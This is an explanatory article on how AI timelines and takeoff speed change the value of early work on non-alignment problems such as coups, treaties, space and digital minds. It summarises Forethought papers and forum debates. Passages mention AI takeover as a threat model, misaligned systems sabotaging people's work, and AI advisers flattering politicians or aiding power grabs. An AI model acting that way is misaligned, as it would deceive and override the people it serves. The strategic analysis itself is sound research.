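# How takeoff speed and timelines change the value of preparing for AI challenges other than alignment

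## Takeoff, timelines and the time available to respond

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that several problems would remain even if AI did what its developers want, and that people cannot leave all of them to later AI. Much of the thinking about advanced AI has instead treated alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, as the only problem that matters. On that view, AI systems far more capable than humans will take control if alignment fails, and people can ask those systems to solve everything else if it succeeds.

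These non-alignment challenges vary widely. One person or a small group could use obedient AI systems to seize a country and keep control of it. Faster research could yield new weapons, from engineered pathogens to swarms of insect-sized drones. Companies may build digital minds, AI systems whose welfare matters morally, before people have agreed on what rights to give them. The first country or company to exploit space resources could turn a short technological lead into a lasting one. Those in power could use AI to entrench their values for a very long time. Competition could favour whoever takes the most risks with safety, and could also push people to hand over more and more of government and the economy to AI. AI could also improve or badly damage the public's ability to tell what is true.

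These challenges are hard mainly because of their pace. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks it likely that AI able to do researchers' work would drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. As a thought experiment, its paper speeds up the last hundred years tenfold. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thought, elections and negotiations would not speed up. For decision-makers, the effect would be like living through ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

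How severe this squeeze becomes depends on how soon powerful AI arrives and how fast it improves afterwards, which are easy to confuse.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated threshold, and forecasters use very different thresholds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A more demanding threshold is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress by much. "Transformative AI" is a looser term for AI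 that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress, and authors define it differently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected less AI progress than occurred.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months to about a year, and a slow one lasts many years. Definitions differ on where takeoff starts and ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic definition runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks, to superintelligence. A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20%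 of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra calls both of Bostrom's end points slippery and prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft.

How takeoff is measured matters for preparation. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI systems improve, from impact takeoff, the speed at which their effects on the world grow. These speeds can differ in an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The takeoff is software-driven if AI improves its algorithms on existing chips, without waiting for new factories. Cotra describes a fast takeoff in which software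 goes far beyond human level within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of invention follows in months, weeks or days. A minister watching factories and hospitals for signs of trouble would see very little until late in such a takeoff.

Crossing timelines with takeoff speed gives four cases.

| | Fast takeoff (months to about a year) | Slow takeoff (many years) |
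|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines (a few years)** | Little time before takeoff, little during it | Little time before takeoff, much during it |
| **Long timelines (a decade or more)** | Much time before takeoff, little during it | Much time before takeoff, much during it |

In a short, fast takeoff, powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's and outpaces it within about a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes a version in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, probably first by one of today's leading American companies. Governments have made only limited use of AI, no binding international agreement exists, and people have little time to use human-level AI before much stronger AI follows.

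In the *short and slow* case, AI matches human researchers soon and then takes years to transform the world. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction hold an extreme version of this view, in which AGI is very near and its large effects are very far off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many there thought this was the safest of the four cases. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside attempt to reconstruct the reasoning, relies heavily on the premise that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, since regulators mostly respond to systems that already exist.

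If timelines are long and takeoff is fast, AI advances suddenly after decades. This could happen if unused computing power builds up, which is called an overhang. A ban on large training runs could create one, and developers could use all of that computing power at once when the ban ended. People would have had plenty of time to prepare, but they would have been preparing for systems they had never seen.

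Long timelines with a slow takeoff give people the most time to respond, both before takeoff and during it. In Forethought's scenario for 2045, AI has been part of ordinary economic life for years before it fully automates AI research, and people may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour during the intelligence explosion. According to the reconstruction of OpenAI's view, this would be safer than short timelines with a slow takeoff if one could simply choose it. But its argument for short timelines depends on the further claim that they make a slow takeoff more likely, which Forethought rejects.

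### Why speed pulls both ways

*Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014) is an early discussion of how takeoff speed should change present work. It is about AI safety, but much of its reasoning also applies to other challenges. In a slow takeoff, researchers would learn what form advanced AI had taken, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also spread, and might lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much work as people had done before, so early work would be a small part of the total. In a fast takeoff, this later work would not happen, so an extra year of early work would make a larger difference.

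Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that direct safety research should mostly assume a fast takeoff, because the research matters most in that case. They did not extend this advice to strategy. Some choices affect how likely a fast takeoff is, and someone who assumes a fast takeoff will overlook the chance to make it slower.

Their calculation concerned human effort, so it is incomplete once AI does research too, because a fast takeoff then also adds research capacity within a few months. In *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on AI strategy research, Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author argue that AI will at some point expand the capacity for such research enormously. A contribution made today could then turn out to be orders of magnitude less valuable, unless it helps before that point or makes the AI help come sooner. They roughly guess that a hundredfold expansion is about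 five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Forethought accepts the argument for some kinds of work, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which will make a difference only until AI transforms drug discovery.

A faster takeoff shortens the response window, the time between a problem becoming clear and people making the decisive choices about it. It also brings strong AI help sooner after the problem appears, which makes early work obsolete sooner. Which of these effects matters most depends on what responding to the problem involves.

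### A model of lead time

The lead time of a response is the time it takes from the start of work to its taking effect. Some of that time goes on cognitive work such as analysis, drafting and calculation, which AI can speed up. The rest is serial human time: parliaments ratify, officials learn, rivals come to trust each other, and one step has to wait for another. The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers:

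**Remaining lead time = serial human part + (cognitive part ÷ AI speed-up)**

Suppose a treaty needs three years of cognitive work and three years of human time that AI can't shorten. If AI makes the cognitive work ten times faster, the treaty takes 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 years. It would fit in an eight-year response window even without the speed-up. It would not fit in a one-year window however much AI sped up the cognitive work, because the three years of human time would remain.

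If diplomats complete 2.5 years of the serial part before the window opens, half a year of human time and 0.3 years of accelerated cognitive work remain, so the treaty is ready 0.8 years after the window opens. If they had spent the same 2.5 years on the cognitive part instead, they would have saved only three months, because AI would have done that work in a tenth of the time.

A research problem that also needs six years of work, but is 95% cognitive, would take 0.3 + 0.57 = 0.87 years with the same tenfold speed-up. Even with a one-year window, it could be deferred, meaning left until later AI can do most of the work. The literature often calls this punting.

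| Response (six years of work in all) | Years left without AI | Years left with a tenfold speed-up | Ready within one year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, nothing done beforehand | 6 | 3.3 | No |
| Treaty, 2.5 years of cognitive part done | 3.5 | 3.05 | No |
| Treaty, 2.5 years of serial part done | 3.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Research problem, nothing done beforehand | 6 | 0.87 | Yes |

The most important assumption is that AI help is usable from the first day of the window. To be usable, AI must be able to do the needed work, people must trust it enough to rely on it, and those who must decide must have access to it. *Which questions can't we punt* stresses that the order in which AI will acquire its abilities is uncertain. Skill at strategic research may therefore come late. Access can also lag. Forethought noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily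 use the most powerful models open to everyone else. If work on the research problem has to wait just two months for usable AI, it takes 1.04 years and misses the one-year window. It also misses the window with a fivefold speed-up, taking 1.44 years.

The model also treats the serial part as fixed, which is probably too strict. Forethought expects AI diplomats could broker deals that human negotiators would miss, though it doubts that even superintelligence would dramatically speed up every new treaty or institution. The model also assumes that early work keeps its value, an assumption that favors early work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned of nearsightedness, the difficulty of doing specific work on a technology whose form nobody yet knows. A treaty that diplomats half finish in advance may turn out to cover the wrong weapons, and some of the 2.5 years would then be lost. Finally, countries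 could lengthen the window. For instance, they could agree to send no settlement probes beyond the solar system for the time being, which would give them more time to decide, with AI help, how to govern what lies there.

The value of a response depends on more than whether it arrives in time. Forethought's 2026 note distinguishes the likelihood of a scenario from leverage, the difference a unit of effort makes if that scenario occurs. A scenario can offer high leverage and still deserve little attention because it is improbable. For non-alignment challenges, the note measures "trajectory impact", which is the improvement in how good the future is if AI does not seize control, multiplied by the chance that it does not. An improvement worth ten points counts for eight if that chance is 80%, and for five if it is 50%. This complicates the case for focusing on fast takeoffs. Early work may be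 most needed there, but Forethought also expects AI takeover to be more likely when takeoff is faster, which makes the work less likely to matter.

### Five positions

Forethought's 2025 paper argues for preparing early, especially for challenges that will arrive, or opportunities to act that will close, before AI can help. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author would leave most questions about the later stages to later AI and focus today's effort on decisions that cannot wait. OpenAI favours releasing steadily stronger systems so that people and institutions can respond to problems as they appear. People who focus on short timelines argue that effort achieves the most in scenarios where advanced AI arrives early, because those scenarios are the most neglected and carry the highest risk of AI takeover. Forethought's 2026 note responds that efforts to improve the future in ways other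 than preventing takeover probably have the most leverage if full automation of AI research is at least ten years away, which is a reason to plan for long and uncertain timelines as well.

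## The case for preparing before a fast takeoff

In Forethought's 2025 paper, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to aligned superintelligence. They argue that for others, its help would come too late or reach the wrong people, and events would move too fast for anyone to make up the lost time.

### A century in ten years

The thought experiment compresses the century from 1925 into a decade. Pilots fly nonstop across the Pacific within the first year, and astronauts reach the Moon by mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The first test of a nuclear bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and after that the world has more than one nuclear close call a year.

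In the 31-hour version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give no source for this figure, which implies a little over three hours at the historical pace.) Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who persuaded his submarine's captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do so. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement after the event, but even 24 hours is far longer than the 20 minutes President Kennedy has in the compressed version.

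The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people do not. They illustrate this with a waking day of an hour and forty minutes, a tenth of the ordinary 16 hours and 40 minutes. If everything sped up together, the outcome would be the same, because Kennedy would also think ten times faster.

Fixed schedules also slow institutions down. Forethought recounts that the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because it has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. At the compressed pace, ten months' worth of technological change would happen during a month's wait. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill considered whether Congress could keep up by sitting around the clock,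 but doubted that this would come close to being enough. Members sitting in relays for all 168 hours of the week would do only about four times as much as in a 40-hour week, while technology would be changing ten times as fast.

MacAskill said in the same interview that the biggest difference between a compressed twentieth century and a real decade of accelerated progress is that fields would speed up unevenly. Mathematics could advance quickly, while new drugs would still need human trials, and an ideal study of how early diet affects lifespan would still take 70 years. The mix of inventions would therefore differ from the twentieth century's. He also thinks a tenfold speedup is a low estimate, and finds it more natural to think of several centuries' progress in a decade.

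Another difference weakens the case for preparing early, because decision-makers in an intelligence explosion would have some AI advisers and the people of the compressed 1920s have none. The thought experiment shows why unaided institutions would struggle, but not how much AI would help them. The argument therefore depends on cases where that help fails.

### When deferring fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some problems for later. They expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences to come late in the process, and see limited value in preparing for them now beyond having a few people who understand them. But they think deferring fails in four kinds of cases.

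Some challenges arrive before AI can manage them. AI might distort public debate before anyone can use AI to protect it. More seriously, a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country. Nobody else could later use superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, since it is easier for AI systems to help willing humans who already hold some power than to take over on their own.

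A faster takeoff shortens the time between the AI that makes a coup possible and the AI that could help to prevent one. If that gap shrinks from five years to three months, plotters have less time to act, but legislators also have only three months to notice the danger and respond. Early work is necessary because the harm from a coup is hard to reverse at either speed.

Precedents are a second reason not to wait. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has been effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Such rules can outlast the circumstances their drafters had in mind, because changing them requires everyone's consent again. This makes early work influential, but it also makes early mistakes more harmful,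 since a badly drafted rule would persist too.

The third problem is time lags, which affect people as well as treaties. If humans remain in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know, and they may be unable to learn the background once the explosion has begun. Slow turnover in office matters most, because it determines who makes the decisions. Political terms last years, chief executives often serve about as long, and finding a replacement can take months or years. A president elected shortly before a one-year takeoff would hold office throughout it, while an eight-year takeoff would give voters at least one more chance to choose.

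Some people will also lose influence during takeoff. AI researchers can now affect companies' behaviour by choosing where to work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could jointly refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They could no longer do this once AI had automated their jobs.

### Agreements that depend on not knowing who will win

In the fourth case, the opportunity disappears when people learn the outcome. Neither the United States nor China yet knows whether it would win a race to superintelligence. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. Once the race was over, the winner would have no incentive to make that promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should want the deal now, because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of everything.

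The expected share is 20% either way, since 0.2 × 100% = 20%. A government that valued every slice of the total equally would be indifferent between the two. A risk-averse government, for which each additional slice is worth less than the one before, would prefer the sure share. For example, if the value of a share equals its square root, having everything is worth 1, and a 20% chance of it is worth 0.2. A sure 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, which is more than twice as much. This government would accept a guaranteed 4% in place of the gamble, since √0.04 = 0.2.

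Economists measure this attitude with an index of relative risk aversion. It is 0 for someone who values every unit equally, 0.5 in the square-root example, and 1 for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. Forethought notes that people usually score above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4.

Moorhouse extended the argument in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In his example, two powers have even odds of winning, and the winner gets 10,000 units of resources while the loser gets one. If both have a risk-aversion index of 1, each values the gamble as highly as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

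His example also shows why the deal has to come early. As one side pulls ahead, it demands more, and less remains to bargain over. The table applies his assumptions to other odds, with larger amounts rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
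| 80% | 1,600 | 6 | 8,400 |
| 95% | 6,300 | 2 | 3,700 |
| 99% | 9,100 | 1 | 900 |

The stronger side would accept an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92%. In a slow takeoff, negotiators might have years before the odds became that lopsided, but in a fast one they might have only months.

The weakest assumption is the one about attitudes to risk. The usual estimates of these attitudes describe people's choices about their own money, but governments or ideological movements may think differently about control of the future. A leader who regards anything short of total victory as defeat would value a 20% share at much less than a fifth of the whole, and so would rather gamble on winning everything.

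A second reason to share applies even to a government that is indifferent to risk. If racing had a one-in-four chance of destroying the prize for everyone, a 20% chance of winning would shrink to 15%, so a guaranteed 20% share would be better. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race formally. In the model, a greater risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy AI despite expecting to lose by it, rather than deterring them. An agreed division of the prize can remove the pressure to be first. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued more generally that rivals with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

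Getting the winner to honour the deal is a harder problem, because no higher authority could compel it. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow in step and retaliate against small breaches, much as Cold War arms control treaties relied on satellites and inspections. This would work only if each side could see the other's strength, no single breach could be decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation. He concedes that the balance could be too fragile. A fast takeoff makes the second condition especially hard to meet, because a few months' lead might be enough to win outright. So early deals are most urgent in the scenario where they would be hardest to enforce. Moorhouse hopes that countries could build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their own makers, but accepts that they would be relatively untested when the deal was made.

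Early deals also bind people before they have had time to reflect. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary that Forethought and Moorhouse posted on a forum, proposed that the parties agree only on the general principles of an exchange and trust wiser people to interpret them fairly later. This would secure consent early and leave much of the thinking until AI could help. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that if the two powers were willing to cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely.

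The argument for agreeing on safeguards before people know who could gain power may be easier to act on within a single country, where courts and legislatures already exist to enforce what people agree. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but resistance to safeguards will grow as it becomes clearer who could gain that power.

### Preparing the help itself

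A second kind of preparation leaves AI to deal with the challenges but changes the help it gives. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to influence when that help arrives, who has it and what character it has.

To get this help sooner, researchers could collect good data in the relevant fields, define questions precisely, and build the software that lets an AI system work on them. As in the lead-time model, getting the help a few months earlier could mean it arrives in time. Commenting on Forethought's forum post about the paper, Greg Colbourn objected that speeding up helpful superintelligence would raise the risk of takeover. Moorhouse replied that he meant making AI more useful for these challenges at a given level of general progress, and did not want to speed up the most advanced systems.

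Giving officials access to advanced AI may not be enough, because they may not trust it, or may follow only the advice they already find appealing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians could get better advice today by listening to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty or personal acquaintance. The number of people with access also matters. If only a few company heads or officials could consult superintelligence, others might be unable to hold them to account. Wider access would reduce that danger, though it would need to exclude knowledge such as how to design bioweapons.

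An AI system's character depends partly on its model specification, the document in which its developer describes how it should behave. An AI adviser could flatter a politician and help with any scheme, or challenge the politician's views and refuse to assist a power grab. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to settle difficult cases in advance. For example, a system might be told to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and then receive a presidential order that may violate the Constitution. Developers would need to decide how sure the system must be of the violation before it refuses. Clear specifications could also help diplomats. If a country could verify that a rival's AI follows a published specification, it would have a better idea of how threatening that AI is.

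People who favour deferring problems to AI should find this part of the argument the easiest to accept, because their plan depends on AI that is available in time, is accessible to the right people, and gives honest advice.

### Whether early preparation would work

The argument so far shows that preparation is needed and that some of it can succeed only if it starts early, but not that it would succeed. Takeoff speed may affect the need for preparation and its chance of success differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society would mishandle some challenge 40% of the time in a slow takeoff and 80% of the time in a fast one. If preparation cut these chances to 25% and 75%, the need would be greater in the fast takeoff, but preparation would reduce the risk three times as much in the slow one (by 15 percentage points rather than 5). MacAskill and Moorhouse give no such estimates,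 so their paper does not establish that preparation is worth more when takeoff is fast.

There is little evidence that early preparation works. The space treaty has lasted for decades, but it has barely been tested, because nobody could mine an asteroid at a profit in that time. MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours a better example. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and thought the work too speculative to have much effect. He now believes he was wrong, because it went on to shape the debate about AI risk. A few people can evidently influence how others later think about a problem, but alignment remains unsolved despite that influence.

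MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that much of the preparation would cost little if the intelligence explosion never came. They compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once smoke is coming under the door. The comparison suits training officials or developing expertise, but it suits binding agreements less well because they risk locking in the wrong terms.

Challenges that nobody can foresee are even harder to prepare for. Nobody in 1925 could have drafted a treaty on fission weapons, and in the compressed century fission is discovered only 200 days before the first test. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many of the century's major challenges were nowhere near foreseeable, so they favour measures that improve decisions on any subject, and narrower ones that look good across many possible futures. For example, a reliable way for hostile governments to consult each other would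 have helped them deal with a weapon that no one had imagined.

They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI having automated half of machine learning researchers' work, so that a series of modest advances doesn't pass without anyone giving a warning. Colbourn doubts that commitments to act once a condition is met would work, because by the time people had confirmed the condition, it might be too late to act.

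General measures are a sensible response to ignorance, but it is less clear why they are needed now. The case against deferring was strongest for particular challenges with particular deadlines, whereas later AI might supply plenty of good judgement on unfamiliar questions. The main reason to begin early is then that it takes time for officials to get practice with AI advice, and grounds for trusting it, and they need both before they depend on it in a crisis.

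### If alignment fails

Colbourn objected mainly that the paper assumes people can align or control superintelligence. He considers AI takeover the default outcome and thinks it takes priority over the other challenges, because they mostly arise only if humans remain in charge. In his view, the only practical response is an enforced global moratorium on building superintelligence.

Moorhouse answered in the same thread that a high risk of takeover reduces but does not eliminate the value of other work. He compared someone who puts the risk at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. Work that matters only if there is no takeover has a 40% chance of mattering by the first person's estimate and a 99% chance by the second's, so the first should value it about 0.4 times as much. Colbourn, who put the risk at around 90%, replied that his multiplier would be 0.1.

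These ratios understate the disagreement, because anyone deciding what to work on has to compare the two kinds of work. Moorhouse assumed that they are equally tractable and neglected, and that the value of preventing takeover rises in proportion to the risk. On those assumptions, an hour spent on other challenges is worth 99 times as much as an hour spent on preventing takeover if the risk is 1%, two-thirds as much if it is 60%, and a ninth as much if it is 90%. MacAskill puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI between 1% and 10%, which helps to explain his priorities. He told 80,000 Hours that he also knows people who put the risk at 70% and support the agenda. At that level, Moorhouse's assumptions make other work worth about 0.43 times as much per hour, but it could still be the better choice if so few people are doing it that each additional hour achieves much more.

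Colbourn then went further, arguing that if the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, preparing for a world that has it is redundant. Moorhouse said this made sense. But even if Colbourn is right, AI well short of superintelligence could help someone stage a coup or make a weapon, so those challenges would remain.

A moratorium would also be an international agreement that takes a long time to prepare. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and Barnett propose one that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that further advances in AI could make it less effective, and they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario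 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, also depends on a verified deal between the United States and China, which delays superintelligence until 2040 (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026). Colbourn and Forethought disagree about what countries should agree to, but either agreement would require negotiators and verification methods to be ready before takeoff begins.

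## The case for leaving problems and money until AI can help

Some people think only alignment matters now and most of this preparation would be wasted. They argue that misaligned superintelligence would make the treaties and safeguards useless, and that aligned superintelligence could supply better ones.

A milder version of the argument assumes only that AI, even if it isn't superintelligent, will do far more work on a problem than people have done so far, and will finish before anyone has to act on the answer. The earlier human work would then add little by comparison.

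Forethought accepts this argument in the case of drug discovery. Suppose AI will find a certain drug in 2031. If chemists working without AI would find it in 2034, their search adds nothing. If they would find it in 2029, patients get the drug two years sooner, which could save many lives, but the search adds no further benefit after 2031. Now suppose scholars work out in 2029 how countries should share the asteroid belt, and nobody needs the answer until 2035. If AI would reach the same answer in 2031, the scholars' work has helped no one.

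Early work may add little in the end, even when AI does not repeat it exactly. A common assumption is that each doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of insight. Under that assumption, one more researcher-year adds about 95 times as much insight after ten researcher-years of work by people as it does after a thousand by humans and AI together.

The danger of coups counts against the claim that only alignment matters. But many questions could still wait until AI can help, and the practical problem is identifying which ones.

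### Which questions can wait

*Which questions can't we punt* proposes a way to decide which questions in AI strategy research can wait. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author ask which decisions people will face over the next few years, and what people will need to know to make them well. This period ends a month or two after the hundredfold expansion in research capacity that they expect, because the new capacity will need a little time to produce results. They assume that AI progress is fairly continuous, so small transformations usually come before large ones of the same kind. If so, AI good enough to help with strategy should exist before AI that forces people to make the hardest choices.

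The case for waiting implies that, for problems that arise later, researchers should assume a question can wait unless they have a specific reason to think it can't. The usual reasons for working on a question, that the field is important and few people work on it, aren't enough. A good reason might be that the problem could arise early, that someone will soon make a decision about it that is hard to undo, or that an answer would make AI's help come sooner or work better. Most fields contain some questions that can wait and some that can't.

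| Field | Leave until AI can help | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Space | How to divide galaxies and enforce the division | What might happen soon after the early period; support for a few basic ideas |
| Digital minds | Exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves | When such minds might appear; provisional protections; early decisions that may stick |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term coups; precedents that will affect later ones |
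| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could lead on to later rules |
| Deals with AI systems | Which goals would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal instead of sabotaging people's work | When AI systems able to make deals will appear; how long it would take to build support for such deals |

The advice on space conflicts with MacAskill and Moorhouse's, though the disagreement is more about timing than principles. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues expect lasting deals about space only after the early period. If diplomats are about to write lasting rules, space would be urgent by their essay's own criteria.

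The essay also makes an exception for work on basic concepts, such as clarifying what should count as a single AI entity. AI might learn to do strategy research with existing concepts before it can develop good new ones, in which case clearer concepts would stay useful for longer. A commenter was sceptical because this kind of work is the slowest to do and hardest to evaluate.

Other commenters questioned how widely the advice applies. One pointed out that strategy research is almost purely cognitive, whereas building systems to detect and stop new diseases involves unavoidable delays, so advice that suits strategy research could be dangerous there. Another thought that research on the welfare of AI systems was worth doing now because bad norms could become entrenched. The same commenter asked why Forethought should do strategy research at all, if so much depends on handing it to AI, instead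 of putting all its effort into making that handover go well. The commenter gave one possible answer, that people find it easier to delegate work they know how to do, much as managers find it easier to hire for jobs they understand.

*What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, a related post, discusses what people need to know soon, a question that came from a retreat session Lizka Vaintrob ran with Cotton-Barratt. Its author worries that people already trust AI with questions that humans should answer and withhold questions from it that it could answer well.

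### How much to discount early work

Ord, who wrote the 2014 paper on takeoff speeds with Cotton-Barratt, commented that the argument would succeed if people knew which questions AI would get to in time. They don't, and this weakens it considerably. Let V be the value of some early work if no AI help comes, and let p be the chance that AI does more than a hundred times as much work on the same question before people need the answer. If AI does, the early work keeps at most about 1% of its value. Its expected value is therefore about

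**(1 − p) × V + p × 0.01V ≈ (1 − p) × V**

If p is 50%, the work is worth half as much as it would be without the prospect of AI help. If p is 90%, it is worth about a tenth as much. (The shortcut fails close to certainty. At 99%, the full formula gives 2% of V, twice what the shortcut gives.)

A factor of two often won't change what someone should do. Ord notes that people differ greatly in how much they can achieve on different topics, so someone's best project on a late problem may well be more than twice as good as their best project on an early one. A factor of ten would change many more decisions.

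The same discount can guide how a whole field divides its effort. Suppose again that each doubling of the work on a question adds the same value, so that value grows with the logarithm of total hours. Once people have done x hours, one more is worth V/x, or (1 − p)V/x with the discount. A field gets the most from its time when an extra hour is worth the same on every question, since otherwise it could gain by moving hours between questions. If the questions are equally important, this happens when x is proportional to 1 − p.

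For example, 100 researchers might have three equally important questions that nobody has studied, with chances of 0%, 50% and 90% that AI will make their work redundant. About 63 of them should work on the first question, 31 on the second and six on the third. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues had recommended only a small first attempt at most questions that can wait, in case they were wrong about the timing, but Ord's calculation supports rather more work on those questions.

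However, this result follows partly from the logarithm, which makes the first few hours on any question enormously valuable. If a study is useless until it reaches a certain size, six researchers might achieve nothing, and the field would do better to leave their question alone. Ord also acknowledged that he had assumed AI would help either overwhelmingly or not at all, and that he didn't know how best to relax this assumption.

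Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagreed about how high p can reasonably go. Ord thinks it rarely exceeds 90%, because outsiders may not have access to the best AI, people may need an analysis early so that others have time to get used to its ideas, and AI may become superb at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy. Cotton-Barratt thinks higher confidence is often justified. He suggested that people living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be much better able to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. He also expects that people will want AI tools for strategy and will build them before AI's most radical effects arrive, though he wouldn't bet everything on this.

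Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but doubted that it should be applied as a simple discount. If early work is useful only when AI help does not arrive in time, researchers should design it for that situation. A plan for governing space, for example, would have to suit officials without AI advisers. Futures without timely AI help also seemed worse to him than futures with it, and he was unsure where present effort would achieve more. If effort achieved twice as much in the futures without help as researchers had assumed, this would cancel a 50% discount.

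Takeoff speed affects p because it changes how long AI has to work on a question before someone decides it. In a slow takeoff, AI able to analyse a treaty might be available for years before the negotiations end. In a fast one, negotiators might make the important choices before anyone has asked AI to analyse the treaty. The case for deferring is therefore strongest for people who expect a slow takeoff, or whose questions will come up only near the end of a fast one.

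### Leaving AI something to continue

Early work may also keep some of its value after AI takes over research. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues this for alignment research that humans alone would need decades to finish. Once AI can do research, people will have to tell it what to pursue, and they can do that well only for ideas that someone has already begun to understand. An unfinished theory can serve as a prompt, and without one people would have to rely more on AI's own judgement about which ideas are promising. Nesov concludes that partial progress is worth making even in the last years or months before takeoff.

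This changes researchers' aim from finishing the work to preparing it for others to finish with AI. One commenter observed that an unfinished agenda helps only if someone with AI labour takes it up, so researchers should make it credible to the leaders of AI companies and leave expensive engineering until AI makes it cheap. Another commenter replied that the companies' leaders hardly matter, because outside researchers can use the public models. That holds only while companies keep selling their best models and outsiders can afford enough computing power.

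A more sceptical commenter guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from policy and the safety of existing systems, and a mistaken theory could send AI in the wrong direction. The commenter's tenfold figure isn't based on a calculation, but the objection is reasonable, since Nesov shows only that unfinished work has some value, not that it is more valuable than what else people could do in the same months.

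Collecting data may be a safer way to prepare now than developing theory. A commenter gave the example of research on ageing, which consists largely of recording slow changes in people's bodies over many years. AI could analyse those records quickly, but it couldn't collect 20 years of them in one year. So in the drug-discovery example, the search for molecules can wait for AI, but collecting the records it will need for that search has to start earlier.

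### Turning AI's labour to defence

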